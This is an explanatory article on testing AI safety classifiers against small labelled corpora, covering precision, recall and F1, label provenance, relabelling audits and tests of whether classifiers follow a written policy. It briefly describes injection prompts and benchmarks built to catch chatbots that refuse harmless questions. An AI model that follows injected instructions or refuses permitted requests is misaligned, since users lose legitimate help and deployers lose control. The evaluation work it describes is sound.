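# What a small labelled corpus can and cannot show about a safety classifier

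## Safety classifiers and the small corpora used to test them

A safety classifier is a model that returns a verdict on whether a piece of text breaks a content policy. Engineers also call it a guard model or a guardrail. Companies use safety classifiers on platforms where people publish posts and around chatbots, where they check the user's prompt, the chatbot's response or both together. To judge a classifier, people usually run it on a test corpus of a few hundred or a few thousand examples, each with a reference label, which is the verdict that the makers of the corpus recorded as correct. The result is a number such as "95% of harmful prompts caught". How much that number shows depends on how the corpus was built and how closely it resembles the texts the classifier will process in use.

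### Before the answer, after it, or on a post

A chatbot can have a classifier in two places. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA (which also makes some of the classifiers compared), calls them the input guard and the output guard. An input guard checks the prompt before the chatbot receives it, so the chatbot doesn't have to generate an answer to a blocked prompt. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. However, the application may have to hold the answer back until the check is done. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, for instance, the scores for a streamed answer arrive only once the whole answer has been generated. On a social platform, the classifier checks posts. These differ from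 chatbot prompts because, as *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out, people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

A classifier's position matters for testing because it determines whether the labels should describe prompts or replies. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the chatbot refuses, an input guard should flag the prompt under almost any policy, but an output guard should allow the reply. A corpus that labels only prompts therefore doesn't test output guards. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on the response read together with its prompt, because they held that the risk of harm arises only when a chatbot complies. Output guards also have a characteristic error, which is to flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI warns developers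 that this can happen.

### Where the policy comes from

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines *content moderation* as a function f_p(x), which equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a target policy p, and 0 otherwise. A verdict can only be correct or incorrect relative to some policy p, and safety classifiers fall into two kinds according to where p comes from.

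A fixed-category classifier learns one list of forbidden categories in training and applies that list whatever the deployer's policy. OpenAI's current moderation model, for example, covers 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence, and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each. A deployer with a different policy can build rules from the scores, though OpenAI warns that these rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. A deployer cannot build such rules for content outside the 13 categories, like advice on which shares to buy, because the model returns no score for it.

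A policy-reading classifier receives a written policy at the time of use, along with the text to be judged. The best-known open example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow compared it with their own classifier in *AprielGuard* (2025). They found that it came with no default policy, so they supplied their own. Artificial Analysis also supplied its own, writing a single broad policy and using it unchanged on three corpora. A published score for such a model therefore measures the model together with the policy it was given, and a deployer using a different policy should not expect the same score.

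Policy-reading takes time and computing power because the model has to process the whole policy for every item. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) add in *PAM* that complex or ambiguous policies require a large, capable base model. They instead turn a deployer's policy into synthetic labelled examples and train a small filter on those. In their tests, this filter ran 5 to 100 times faster than policy-reading models. Once trained, it is a fixed-category classifier that uses the deployer's own categories, so it must be retrained when the policy changes.

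The two kinds can overlap. ServiceNow's researchers describe ShieldGemma, a Google model, as aimed at four categories of harm, but Artificial Analysis ran it with its own broader guideline, because the model accepts one as input. A model that accepts a policy may not follow it, so that needs a separate test.

### One two-by-two table

Most classifiers give each item a score, flag the item if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise let it through. Comparing these verdicts with the reference labels gives four counts.

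Take an invented example. A corpus holds 600 items in 12 categories of harm, and each category has 25 violating items, which the policy forbids, and 25 permitted items, which it allows. An equally invented classifier produces these counts:

| Invented example | Violating items | Permitted items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 9 | 294 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 291 | 306 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 600 |

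Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 285 of 300, or 95%. The miss rate is the rest of that column, 15 of 300, or 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 9 of 300, or 3%. (Statisticians call it the false positive rate, and some reports give its complement, specificity, here 97%.) Each figure uses only one column, so adding more permitted items of the same sort would not change recall.

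Precision is the share of flagged items that are violating, which here is 285 of 294, or 96.9%. F1, the figure most often listed first in comparisons, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is about 0.96 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so a classifier with 100% recall and 10% precision gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

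Prevalence is the share of violating items in a set of texts, and in the invented corpus it is 50%. With recall r, false alarm rate f and prevalence π, precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). F1 is computed from precision and recall, so it also depends on prevalence. A classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on the invented corpus, but 1.0 on a corpus with no permitted items, where every flag is correct. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high for a classifier that flags nothing. If 7% of items are violating, that classifier is 93% accurate. Markov, Zhang and colleagues rejected accuracy for auditing their annotators for this reason in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's earlier moderation model.

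All of these numbers except prevalence depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers recall and the false alarm rate or leaves them unchanged; lowering it does the reverse. Published tests sometimes use different thresholds for the same classifier. For Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, Lin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, as its website recommends, while Vidgen and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to the highest of its scores. Some models output labels that require a similar choice. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, so the tester has to decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

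### The corpora in common use

The same few corpora are used repeatedly to test safety classifiers. Astroware AI tested its input guard on seven sets (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). Six are in the table below, and the seventh is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote to catch chatbots that refuse harmless questions (*XSTest*, 2023). Artificial Analysis used XSTest, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat. Markov and colleagues do not state the size of OpenAI's 2022 set, so the figure of 1,680 samples comes from the name of the single data file in mmathys's public copy (*openai-moderation-api-evaluation*).

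| Corpus | Contents and source | Unit labelled | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 1,680 texts, from the public web and from language models | A single text, with up to eight category labels | Testing a moderation model against OpenAI's own categories |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot demo; 7.1% toxic; half for training, half for testing | The user's first prompt | Detecting toxicity in chatbot traffic |
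| XSTest | 450 hand-written questions: 250 safe, 200 unsafe | A prompt | Finding chatbots that refuse safe requests |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 hand-written prompts, all unsafe, 20 in each of five harm areas | A prompt | A quick first check of chatbots for severe failures |
| HarmBench | Harmful and adversarial prompts | A prompt, in Astroware's use | Testing behaviour under harmful and adversarial requests |
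| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt-safety examples | A prompt, in Astroware's use | General testing of prompt safety |
| WildGuardTest | About 1,725 items by Artificial Analysis' count, part synthetic and part human-written | Prompt harm, response harm and refusal, each with its own label | Testing the detection of harm and of refusals |

Several of these corpora were designed for other purposes. XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests, for example, test whether a chatbot refuses. To use them on a classifier, a tester treats "should refuse" as "should flag". That seems reasonable, but the original design still limits what the corpora can measure. SimpleSafetyTests has no permitted prompts, so its prompts can measure only recall, and F1 on them depends on recall alone. Vidgen and colleagues instead tested classifiers on 3,000 chatbot responses to the prompts, which they had labelled and of which 608 were unsafe. XSTest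 was built mainly for its safe questions. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe ones by minimal edits, such as turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person, and they state that these contrasts are not a comprehensive test of safety.

Some texts in OpenAI's set are labelled for certain categories and left blank for others, as the rows in Hugging Face's *openai moderation api evaluation* show. A post may have a label for self-harm but none for hate. If a scorer counts the blanks as "permitted", anything the classifier flags in those categories will count as a false alarm, even though nobody has checked whether it is one. OpenAI released the set alongside the classifier in August 2022, with the announcement *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). It used the set again for its September 2024 successor model, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation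 information for developers*, and Astroware was still reporting results on it in July 2026.

Artificial Analysis gives its three corpora equal weight in the headline F1 so that the larger ToxicChat does not dominate. If errors counted alike in both corpora, one XSTest question would move the average about as much as eleven ToxicChat prompts. Equal weighting and weighting by size are both valid, but neither matches any deployer's traffic.

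### Why they are small

Labels from people who know the policy cost money. Vidgen and colleagues had three trained annotators judge each of their 3,000 responses, and call the process labour-intensive and expensive. ToxicChat's four annotators were researchers on the project, because the prompts might contain personal information and the team did not want to give them to crowd workers. To save effort, the team first ran Perspective API and accepted as non-toxic any prompt it scored very low, which covered 4,668 of the 7,599 prompts in the first round. On a trial sample, the team estimated that this missed one toxic prompt in 48. That is a small loss, but the missed prompts are all ones that an existing classifier rated harmless.

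Harmful text is also rare in ordinary traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. At those rates, finding 25 examples would mean reading about 62,500 random prompts for self-harm and about 147,000 for threatening hate, so test corpora are built in other ways. Markov's team at OpenAI used its current model to select texts that looked violating or uncertain. In the training data, this raised the share with at least one undesired label from 3.4% to about 40%. Other researchers write the items themselves. Both methods produce enough violating examples, but neither supports a claim that the mix resembles real use. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that actual users may seldom type the prompts in their test set.

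The budget also has to cover many kinds of harm. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts in five areas, or 20 for each, so a single error moves an area's result by five percentage points. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts in its test half, but only about 360 are toxic, and those cover every variety of toxicity. The invented corpus has 300 violating items, or 25 in each of its 12 categories. The 15 misses could be spread across the categories, or they could all be in one, where recall would then be 40% while the other eleven had 100%. Overall recall is 95% either way. If a maker adds a thirteenth category without adding money, each category gets fewer items, and its result is compatible with a wider range of true values.

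### What can differ in deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between test and deployment that affects the score. Let x be a text and y its correct label, violating or permitted. Then P(x) describes which texts occur and how often, P(y) is the prevalence, and P(y|x) is the rule that assigns a label to a given text. If the policy leaves no room for judgement, the rule is the function f_p from above. If careful annotators could label the same text differently, the rule is a probability. The three are linked, since prevalence is the rule averaged over the texts that occur, but each still needs a separate check.

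The inputs a classifier receives in use may differ from those in the corpus. For example, the corpus might consist of one-sentence questions, while the classifier is used at an insurance company where customers paste in whole letters.

Prevalence, the proportion of texts that are violating, can differ between the test corpus and deployment even if the violating and non-violating texts each look the same in both. Half of the invented corpus is violating, while a homework chatbot might see one violating prompt in a thousand. If only prevalence differs, recall and the false alarm rate stay the same as in the test, but precision changes.

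The correct label for a question depends on the policy in force. For example, "Which beer goes well with grilled chicken?" is permitted for a supermarket's assistant but forbidden for a service aimed at children under 13. A fixed-category classifier will return the same verdict in both places, but the corpus's reference label will be wrong in one of them.

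## Finding the policy behind the labels

A reference label records someone's decision, under some rule, about some unit of text. When a classifier's verdict differs from the label, the classifier may have made a mistake. It may also have applied a different rule, or judged only the prompt when the annotator judged the whole exchange. The score counts all three as errors. To tell them apart, a tester obtains the annotators' guide, notes which unit they labelled, and compares the corpus's categories with the deployer's own policy. People who know that policy then relabel a random sample of the corpus.

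### The question that annotators answered

Small changes in the question annotators are asked can change their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of asking, using four datasets that each mimicked a different policy. One held photos of dogs, which might break an apartment building's rule against aggressive breeds, and another held images to check against a dress code. According to Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article about the experiment, one group of participants never saw the rule and marked whether each item had three factual features, such as an aggressive-looking dog. The researchers used those answers to decide whether the item broke the rule, so a photo counted as a violation if the participant had marked the dog as aggressive. The other group read the rule, then said whether each item broke it and why. The researchers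 call labels about features descriptive and labels about rule-breaking normative.

The descriptive labels contained significantly more violations. The average absolute difference between the two kinds of label ranged from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs. The team did not test why, but Zewe reports Balagopalan's guess that people think about rule violations differently from facts and are generally more lenient when they have to pass judgement.

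The difference between descriptive and normative labels also affects models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues used one of the four datasets to train a model on each kind of label. The model trained on descriptive labels predicted violations that people who knew the rule would not have found, and it was even less accurate on items that people had disagreed about. They report that the kind of label can affect performance more than factors that get much more attention, such as dataset size.

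For a safety corpus, the equivalent choice is between "Does this text contain obscene language?" and "Does this text break the platform's policy on explicit language?" If the annotators answered the first question, the corpus probably has more violating labels than the policy justifies, and a classifier that applied the policy correctly would appear to miss violations. The 8% and 20% come from photographs, so a tester can't use them to estimate the size of the excess in a corpus of prompts, but they do suggest that the error will be toward too many violating labels.

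*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "descriptive" in another sense. In descriptive annotation, annotators are encouraged to give their own opinions, and their disagreement shows how opinions differ. In prescriptive annotation, they are all asked to apply one view set out in the annotation guide, so disagreement suggests that an annotator made a mistake or that the guide is unclear. Testing a classifier against a written policy calls for prescriptive labels, because a majority vote over personal opinions shows what most of those annotators found offensive, which may not match any company's written policy.

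A tester reading an annotation guide should look for the exact question, the definitions and exceptions, and what the annotators could see besides the text. The tester should also check how annotators were told to treat doubtful cases and how several people's votes were combined into one label. This information can be hard to get. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the dog-photo experiment, told Zewe that it may be in a paper's appendix, or that a private company may not reveal it at all. Without the guide, the tester can only infer the rule from the labelled items, and should report the result as a guess.

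### Prompt, response or exchange

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested the common practice of treating a harmful prompt as a stand-in for a harmful conversation. They collected 6,000 prompts from four public sources that had already labelled them malicious or benign. Seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered every prompt, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The source's label for the prompt matched the judge's label for the exchange on 50.46% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

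Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label, then κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.06 between the sources' labels and the judge's. The sources labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, while the judge labelled 3.66% of the exchanges harmful, so they would agree about 47% of the time by chance.

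Nearly all the disagreements were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. The published totals imply that only a few dozen of the 1,535 harmful responses followed prompts labelled benign. As a predictor of harmful exchanges, the prompt label would therefore have a recall of about 97% and a precision of about 7%. An input guard that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would stop almost all the harmful exchanges, and many in which the chatbot would have refused or given a harmless answer.

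The judge's labels are not the main cause of this gap. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and the prompt labels matched one person's labels on 61% of them, the other's on 57%, and the judge's on 63%. Agreement was higher on these pairs than in the full corpus, at least partly because harmful responses were more common. The judge marked 163 of these pairs (15.5%) as harmful.

Some of the gap, however, comes from the labelling rule rather than the unit being labelled. In one of the four sources, AdvBench, "malicious" means that the prompt gives a harmful instruction. In two others, it means the prompt is an injection, an attempt to make the system ignore its own instructions. The fourth source supplied only benign prompts. Mishra and colleagues point out this difference, which could matter a lot because, by their counts, 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious labels come from the two injection sources.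 A chatbot can follow an injected instruction to write a poem without producing anything harmful. The 50.46% is therefore a poor estimate of how often labels would change if annotators kept the same policy but also looked at the response.

Exchange labels are limited because they depend on which model wrote the response. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. So even if a corpus labels an older chatbot's responses correctly, it may be a poor guide to the responses an output guard would have to check from a newer one.

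### Comparing the categories with the deployer's policy

Once the tester knows the rule and the unit, the next step is to match each category in the corpus to part of the deployer's policy. Category names are a poor guide, because two policies can use the same name for different rules. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares existing classifiers with a system in which language models argue about whether a response breaks a policy and another model gives the verdict. The rules given to Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard for this comparison both included a category for specialised advice. Llama Guard 4's version forbids professional medical, legal and financial advice. The version for gpt-oss-safeguard, based on a standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, forbids advice that lacks a clear disclaimer. A response that suggests a dose of painkiller and tells the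 user to check with a pharmacist could therefore violate one policy and comply with the other.

A policy's general provisions can affect labels as much as its categories do. Under the MLCommons-based policy, the classifier should assume benign intent in ambiguous cases, except those involving the sexual exploitation of children. If the annotators of a corpus assumed the opposite, they would label borderline items in every other category differently.

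A single difference between the corpus's policy and the deployer's can change a classifier's score. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose that one of the 12 categories is gambling and the deployer is a licensed betting company whose policy permits all 25 gambling items labelled violating in the corpus. The classifier flags 24 of them. Those flags are correct under the corpus labels but false alarms under the deployer's policy, and the one item the classifier missed becomes a correct verdict.

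| Invented example | Under the corpus's policy | Under the deployer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 285 of 300 (95%) | 261 of 275 (94.9%) |
| False alarm rate | 9 of 300 (3%) | 33 of 325 (10.2%) |
| Precision | 285 of 294 (96.9%) | 261 of 294 (88.8%) |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The classifier hasn't changed, and it flags the same 294 items in both columns. Recall barely moves, so a tester who looked only at recall would not notice a problem. The false alarm rate more than triples, and the betting company's customers would probably find the classifier unusable, since it blocks nearly every question of the kind they came to ask. (A policy-reading classifier might do better if it received the company's policy.)

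When the deployer's policy is stricter than the corpus's, some permitted items become violating, and the tester can relabel them in the same way. But if the policy forbids something the corpus doesn't contain, the tester has to write or collect new items. For example, the betting company might forbid tips on which horse to back, and a corpus with no such tips will produce the same score whether or not the classifier catches them.

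Many categories will match only in part, as the two rules on specialised advice do. For those, somebody has to read the items.

### Relabelling a sample

The people who relabel should know the deployer's policy but should not see the reference label or the classifier's verdict, because they may go along with an existing answer, particularly on borderline items. The sample should be random, since a sample of difficult or suspicious items will make the corpus look worse than it is. At least two people should label each item so that the tester can see how often they disagree with each other.

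In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. Six university students read the prompts individually, without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence on the user's aim and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. They used WildGuard's category definitions and first labelled 30 shared prompts to calibrate their ratings. The researchers later reduced the scale to safe or harmful. Removing nonsensical and unusable items left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

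The new labels agreed with the originals for 72.5% of the prompts. The students judged 15.2% harmful that the corpus had labelled safe, and 12.3% safe that it had labelled harmful. These must be shares of all the prompts, because the three figures add up to 100%, although the paper's wording could suggest that 15.2% is a share of only the prompts originally labelled safe. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which try to disguise their purpose, and 7.0% of the rest. These must likewise be shares of all the prompts of each type, because about 70% of the prompts were adversarial, and weighting the two figures accordingly gives 15.2% again.

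The 27.5% figure comes from prompts chosen for their difficulty, so it does not show how much of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts to which the three gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%, only slightly higher than the students' agreement with the original labels. A model trained on the new labels scored slightly higher on held-out data than one trained on the originals (a mean F1 of 0.811 against 0.800), which is some evidence that the new labels are better. A more cautious reading is that two careful people with the same definitions will often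 disagree on prompts like these, and no choice of reference label will remove that uncertainty from the score.

Suleymanov and colleagues instead looked at cases where CourtGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label, and changed the label only if three human auditors unanimously agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.4% of the labels in their ToxicChat sample and 14.7% in their sample from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels. The auditors changed the label to unsafe for a HarmBench response that named fentanyl precursors to someone who claimed to be a researcher, and to safe for a BeaverTails answer explaining that foxglove has medical uses and can be toxic.

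The paper describes these changes as removing label noise, but the more careful account in its appendix attributes many of them to differences in policy or in the unit labelled. For instance, CourtGuard judges responses, while ToxicChat's labels describe the user's prompt. Some ToxicChat items had no response, and the auditors marked these safe because an empty response can't do any harm, even if the prompt was as toxic as its label indicated. HarmBench's labels record whether an attack produced a clear instance of a particular harmful behaviour, which is a narrower test than whether the response breaks any rule. A tester who changed these labels without recording the reason would lose track of these differences, which are the audit's most useful finding.

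The team's selection of items also favours its own system. Every label the team changed had disagreed with CourtGuard and now agrees with it. After the changes, the F1 of CourtGuard's best version on ToxicChat rose from 0.58 to 0.78. The rise can't all be due to the selection, because classifiers that had no part in the audit improved too. WildGuard, a fixed-category classifier, went from 0.53 to 0.66, and gpt-oss-safeguard from 0.32 to 0.50. Averaged over all the benchmarks, CourtGuard and WildGuard each gained 0.04, which left CourtGuard's lead at 0.02. The audit probably corrected some labels that were wrong for this policy, but it can't show how many wrong labels remain, because nobody checked the items on which CourtGuard and the benchmark agreed.

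A random sample avoids that problem. Suppose the deployer in the invented example draws 60 items labelled violating and 60 labelled permitted, all from categories that its policy treats in the same way as the corpus does. The relabellers change 6 of the violating labels to permitted and 3 of the permitted labels to violating. Agreement is 111 of 120, or 92.5%, and kappa is 0.85. The report should also give the direction of the changes and their denominators, which are 10% of the violating labels and 5% of the permitted ones. As shares of the whole sample, the same changes would be 5% and 2.5%, so a reader who assumed the wrong denominator would be off by a factor of two. The direction matters because the two kinds of labelling error affect different figures. When an item is wrongly labelled violating, flagging it is scored as a correct detection although it is a false alarm, and letting it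 through is scored as a miss although it is correct.

### When a developer reviews only the failures

Developers sometimes relabel a corpus themselves and publish a corrected score. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware's team reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the English-language corpora they tested it on. They judged each case by HaloGuard's constitution, the written policy from which they had generated its training data. They attributed 648 cases (45.6%) to classifier errors and 731 (51.5%) to mislabels in the corpora, and classed 41 (2.9%) as controversial. Mislabels accounted for 77% of the misses but 3% of the false alarms. After correction, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, its false alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

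Astroware published the raw figures next to the corrected ones, and some of its examples are persuasive. Few policies would forbid "Tell me a joke about men" or "Write a plan for world domination", but both were labelled harmful in a corpus. Astroware says this happens because annotators tend to label borderline content as harmful, which fits what Balagopalan and colleagues found about descriptive labels.

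Another explanation for the gap between 77% and 3% is that the constitution forbids less than the corpora do. Messages that the corpora forbid and the constitution permits would then tend to show up as misses, which the reviewers would call mislabels, and no matching group of false alarms would appear. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a reason to think that this happened at least some of the time. It says that the classifier is meant to detect requests for harmful help, and that it correctly gives a score near zero to a user who merely swears at the chatbot. An abusive message that ToxicChat's annotators labelled toxic would therefore be a mislabel by HaloGuard's rule, but a miss by ToxicChat's rule and for a deployer who wants to block abuse.

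Some of the corrected figures are also hard to reproduce. In one of the two rounds of testing, the team reviewed 74% of the misses. If 77% of those were mislabelled, correcting them would remove about 57% of all misses and lower the miss rate to about 4.3%, not the published 3.1%. Astroware attributes the fall in the false alarm rate mainly to the relabelled misses, which increase the number of permitted items in the denominator. That number would have to grow by about a third to lower the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. Since the relabelled misses are only about 5% of the violating items, the corpus would need roughly six violating items for every permitted one. The published figures are averages over several corpora, which may explain part of the difference.

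The corrected figures are not necessarily the conservative lower bound on performance that Astroware describes. Its reason is that the team left controversial and unreviewed cases as failures, but the classifier can also agree with a wrong label. Those cases never reached the reviewers, and the score counts them as successes. Some will be harmless texts that the corpus labels violating and the classifier flags. There should be a fair number of these if annotators over-label borderline content, as Astroware believes. Others will be harmful texts that the corpus labels permitted and the classifier lets through.

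The invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers check the 15 misses and 9 false alarms, and decide that 12 of the misses are mislabelled and all the false alarms are genuine, which is close to Astroware's proportions. Suppose they then check the other 576 items. They find that the policy permits 14 of the 285 flagged items labelled as violating, and forbids 9 of the 291 unflagged items labelled as permitted.

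| Invented example | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 15 of 300 (5.0%) | 9 of 300 (3.0%) | 0.96 |
| After review of the failures only | 3 of 288 (1.0%) | 9 of 312 (2.9%) | 0.98 |
| After review of all 600 items | 12 of 283 (4.2%) | 23 of 317 (7.3%) | 0.94 |

Reviewing only the failures raises F1 from 0.96 to 0.98, while the full review lowers it to 0.94. Only 4% of the items that the partial review skips have wrong labels, but it skips so many items that these errors outweigh the corrections. Nobody knows whether HaloGuard's real figures would move this far, or in this direction. They could be better than the corrected figures if few of the agreements are mislabelled and many of the unreviewed failures are. But the review can't establish a lower bound, because it only turned failures into successes. To check the claim, Astroware could mix a random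 sample of the agreements with the failures and have people label them all without knowing which were which.

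## Testing whether the classifier follows the policy

A classifier can score well on a corpus without using the policy. Much of what policies forbid looks alarming, so a model that flags anything about poison, weapons or sex will often match the reference labels. A fixed-category classifier is designed to work roughly this way. A policy-reading classifier should apply the rules it receives, but a high score under one policy can't show that it does.

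As before, f_p(x) is the correct verdict on text x under policy p, and g(x, p) is the classifier's verdict. In a test with only one policy, a classifier that ignores p can still match f_p(x) on every item. To detect this, the tester needs a second policy q and texts for which f_p(x) and f_q(x) differ. A classifier that ignores the policy gives each of these texts the same verdict under both policies, so it gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy is 50%, but its paired score, the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, is 0. Tossing a coin for each verdict also gives 50% accuracy on average, but a paired score of 25%.

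### One post under changing rules

Take an invented forum for pet owners, with a policy of three rules:

1. No advice on using poison.
2. No insults.
3. No offers to sell animals.

A member posts, "The quickest way to get rid of rats in a loft is poison bait." The post breaks only rule 1. The tester then changes the policy but not the post.

| Invented example: change to the policy | Correct verdict | Classifier that flags anything about poison |
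|---|---|---|
| None | Violating | Right |
| Remove rule 1 | Permitted | Wrong |
| Move rule 1 to the end | Violating | Right |
| Swap in a pest-control firm's policy, which forbids only advice on poisoning people or pets | Permitted | Wrong |
| Add "Rule 1 does not cover rats or mice" | Permitted | Wrong |
| Add "Rule 1 does not cover wasps" | Violating | Right |
| Add "A class B animal is any rodent. Rule 1 does not cover class B animals" | Permitted | Wrong |

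In the removal test, the tester has to delete every rule that the post breaks. If the forum also had a rule against harming animals, deleting rule 1 alone would leave the post in violation of the policy. The reordering test works only if no rule's meaning depends on its position, as it would if a rule referred to "the rule above". A classifier that ignores the policy always passes this test, so the test is useful only alongside the others.

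The exception for wasps is a control. Without it, a classifier could pass by permitting the post whenever the policy contains any exception. The test with the new term is harder than the one with the plain exception because the classifier has to use the definition to identify a rat as a class B animal.

The test set also needs posts that look harmless but break a rule, such as "Two kittens, £40 each". A classifier that relies on alarming words will allow this post both before and after the tester removes rule 3, but allowing it is correct only after the rule is removed.

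### Removing and reordering rules

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran the removal test on three models. Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DynaGuard-8B is a specialised policy-reading classifier. The test items seem to come from DynaBench, because the F1 scores match those published for an altered version of that dataset. Each text in DynaBench has its own list of rules, about 14 on average. For each violating item, the researchers deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". In a separate test on another dataset, GuardSet-X, they reordered the rules.

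| Model | Verdict turned to safe after removal | Same verdict in every order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B had the highest F1 of the three under the full policy (56.6%) but the worst result when rules were removed, still flagging nearly two thirds of the items that had broken them. Li and colleagues think that fine-tuning it as a guardrail weakened its ability to reason about rules, an ability general models keep, so that it relies on what the content looks like. That is plausible, but the probe didn't include the model DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from, so it can't show that the training caused the loss.

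When the researchers withheld the whole list of rules, all three models called nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B apparently needs some rules before it flags a text, but it often doesn't need the rule that the text breaks. A tester who compared only the full policy with no policy would have missed that the relevant rule is often unnecessary.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B may overstate how well it follows the policy. Its F1 under the full policy was only 26.9%, which suggests that it already called most violating items safe, and a model that calls everything safe will still do so after the removal. The published definition of the measure doesn't specify whether such items count as turned. Results on the altered version of DynaBench also suggest that Qwen3-4B tends to call items safe. Li and colleagues made this version by shuffling half of the rule lists and, for 30% of the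 violating items, removing the broken rules. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, presumably because "safe" was now the right answer more often, while the accuracy of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version of the specialised classifier, fell from 71.8% to 59.5%.

Counting pairs avoids the ambiguity. Suppose that for each of the 300 violating items in the invented corpus, the tester removes the rule it breaks, and the classifier now lets 120 of the items through. That is 40%, but the classifier had already missed 15 of those 120 under the full policy. It gave the right verdict both times on 105 of the 300, or 35%. The difference is small because recall was 95%. For a classifier with a recall of 20%, most of the apparent success could come from items that it never flagged.

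In the reordering test, DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict on 13% of items and lost 7.4 points of accuracy. A fourth model, GuardReasoner-3B, changed its verdict on 34% and became more accurate, going from 60.7% to 67.1%. Average accuracy can therefore hide how often the order matters, and a tester should count the changed verdicts directly. (The researchers also cite large standard deviations as evidence of arbitrary changes. These add nothing, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure follows from its mean.)

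### Swapping a strict policy for a permissive one

The clearest paired scores come from image classifiers. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built PolicyShiftBench from 265 images and 28 policies, each for a setting such as medical education, journalism or a family platform. Every image appears with several combinations of policies, for a total of 2,000 cases. All but three of the images are permitted in some cases and blocked in others. To produce the labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as a visible weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy's rules to the majority answers. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels matched them 88% to 90% of the time.

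GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 had almost the same F1 on this benchmark (59.2% and 57.8%), but their paired scores were 3.2% and 45.5%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's accuracy was 52.2%, close to the 50% that a classifier gets on pairs by ignoring the policy. Its F1 looks respectable only because about half of the cases violate the policy, which means that flagging every case would score about 67%.

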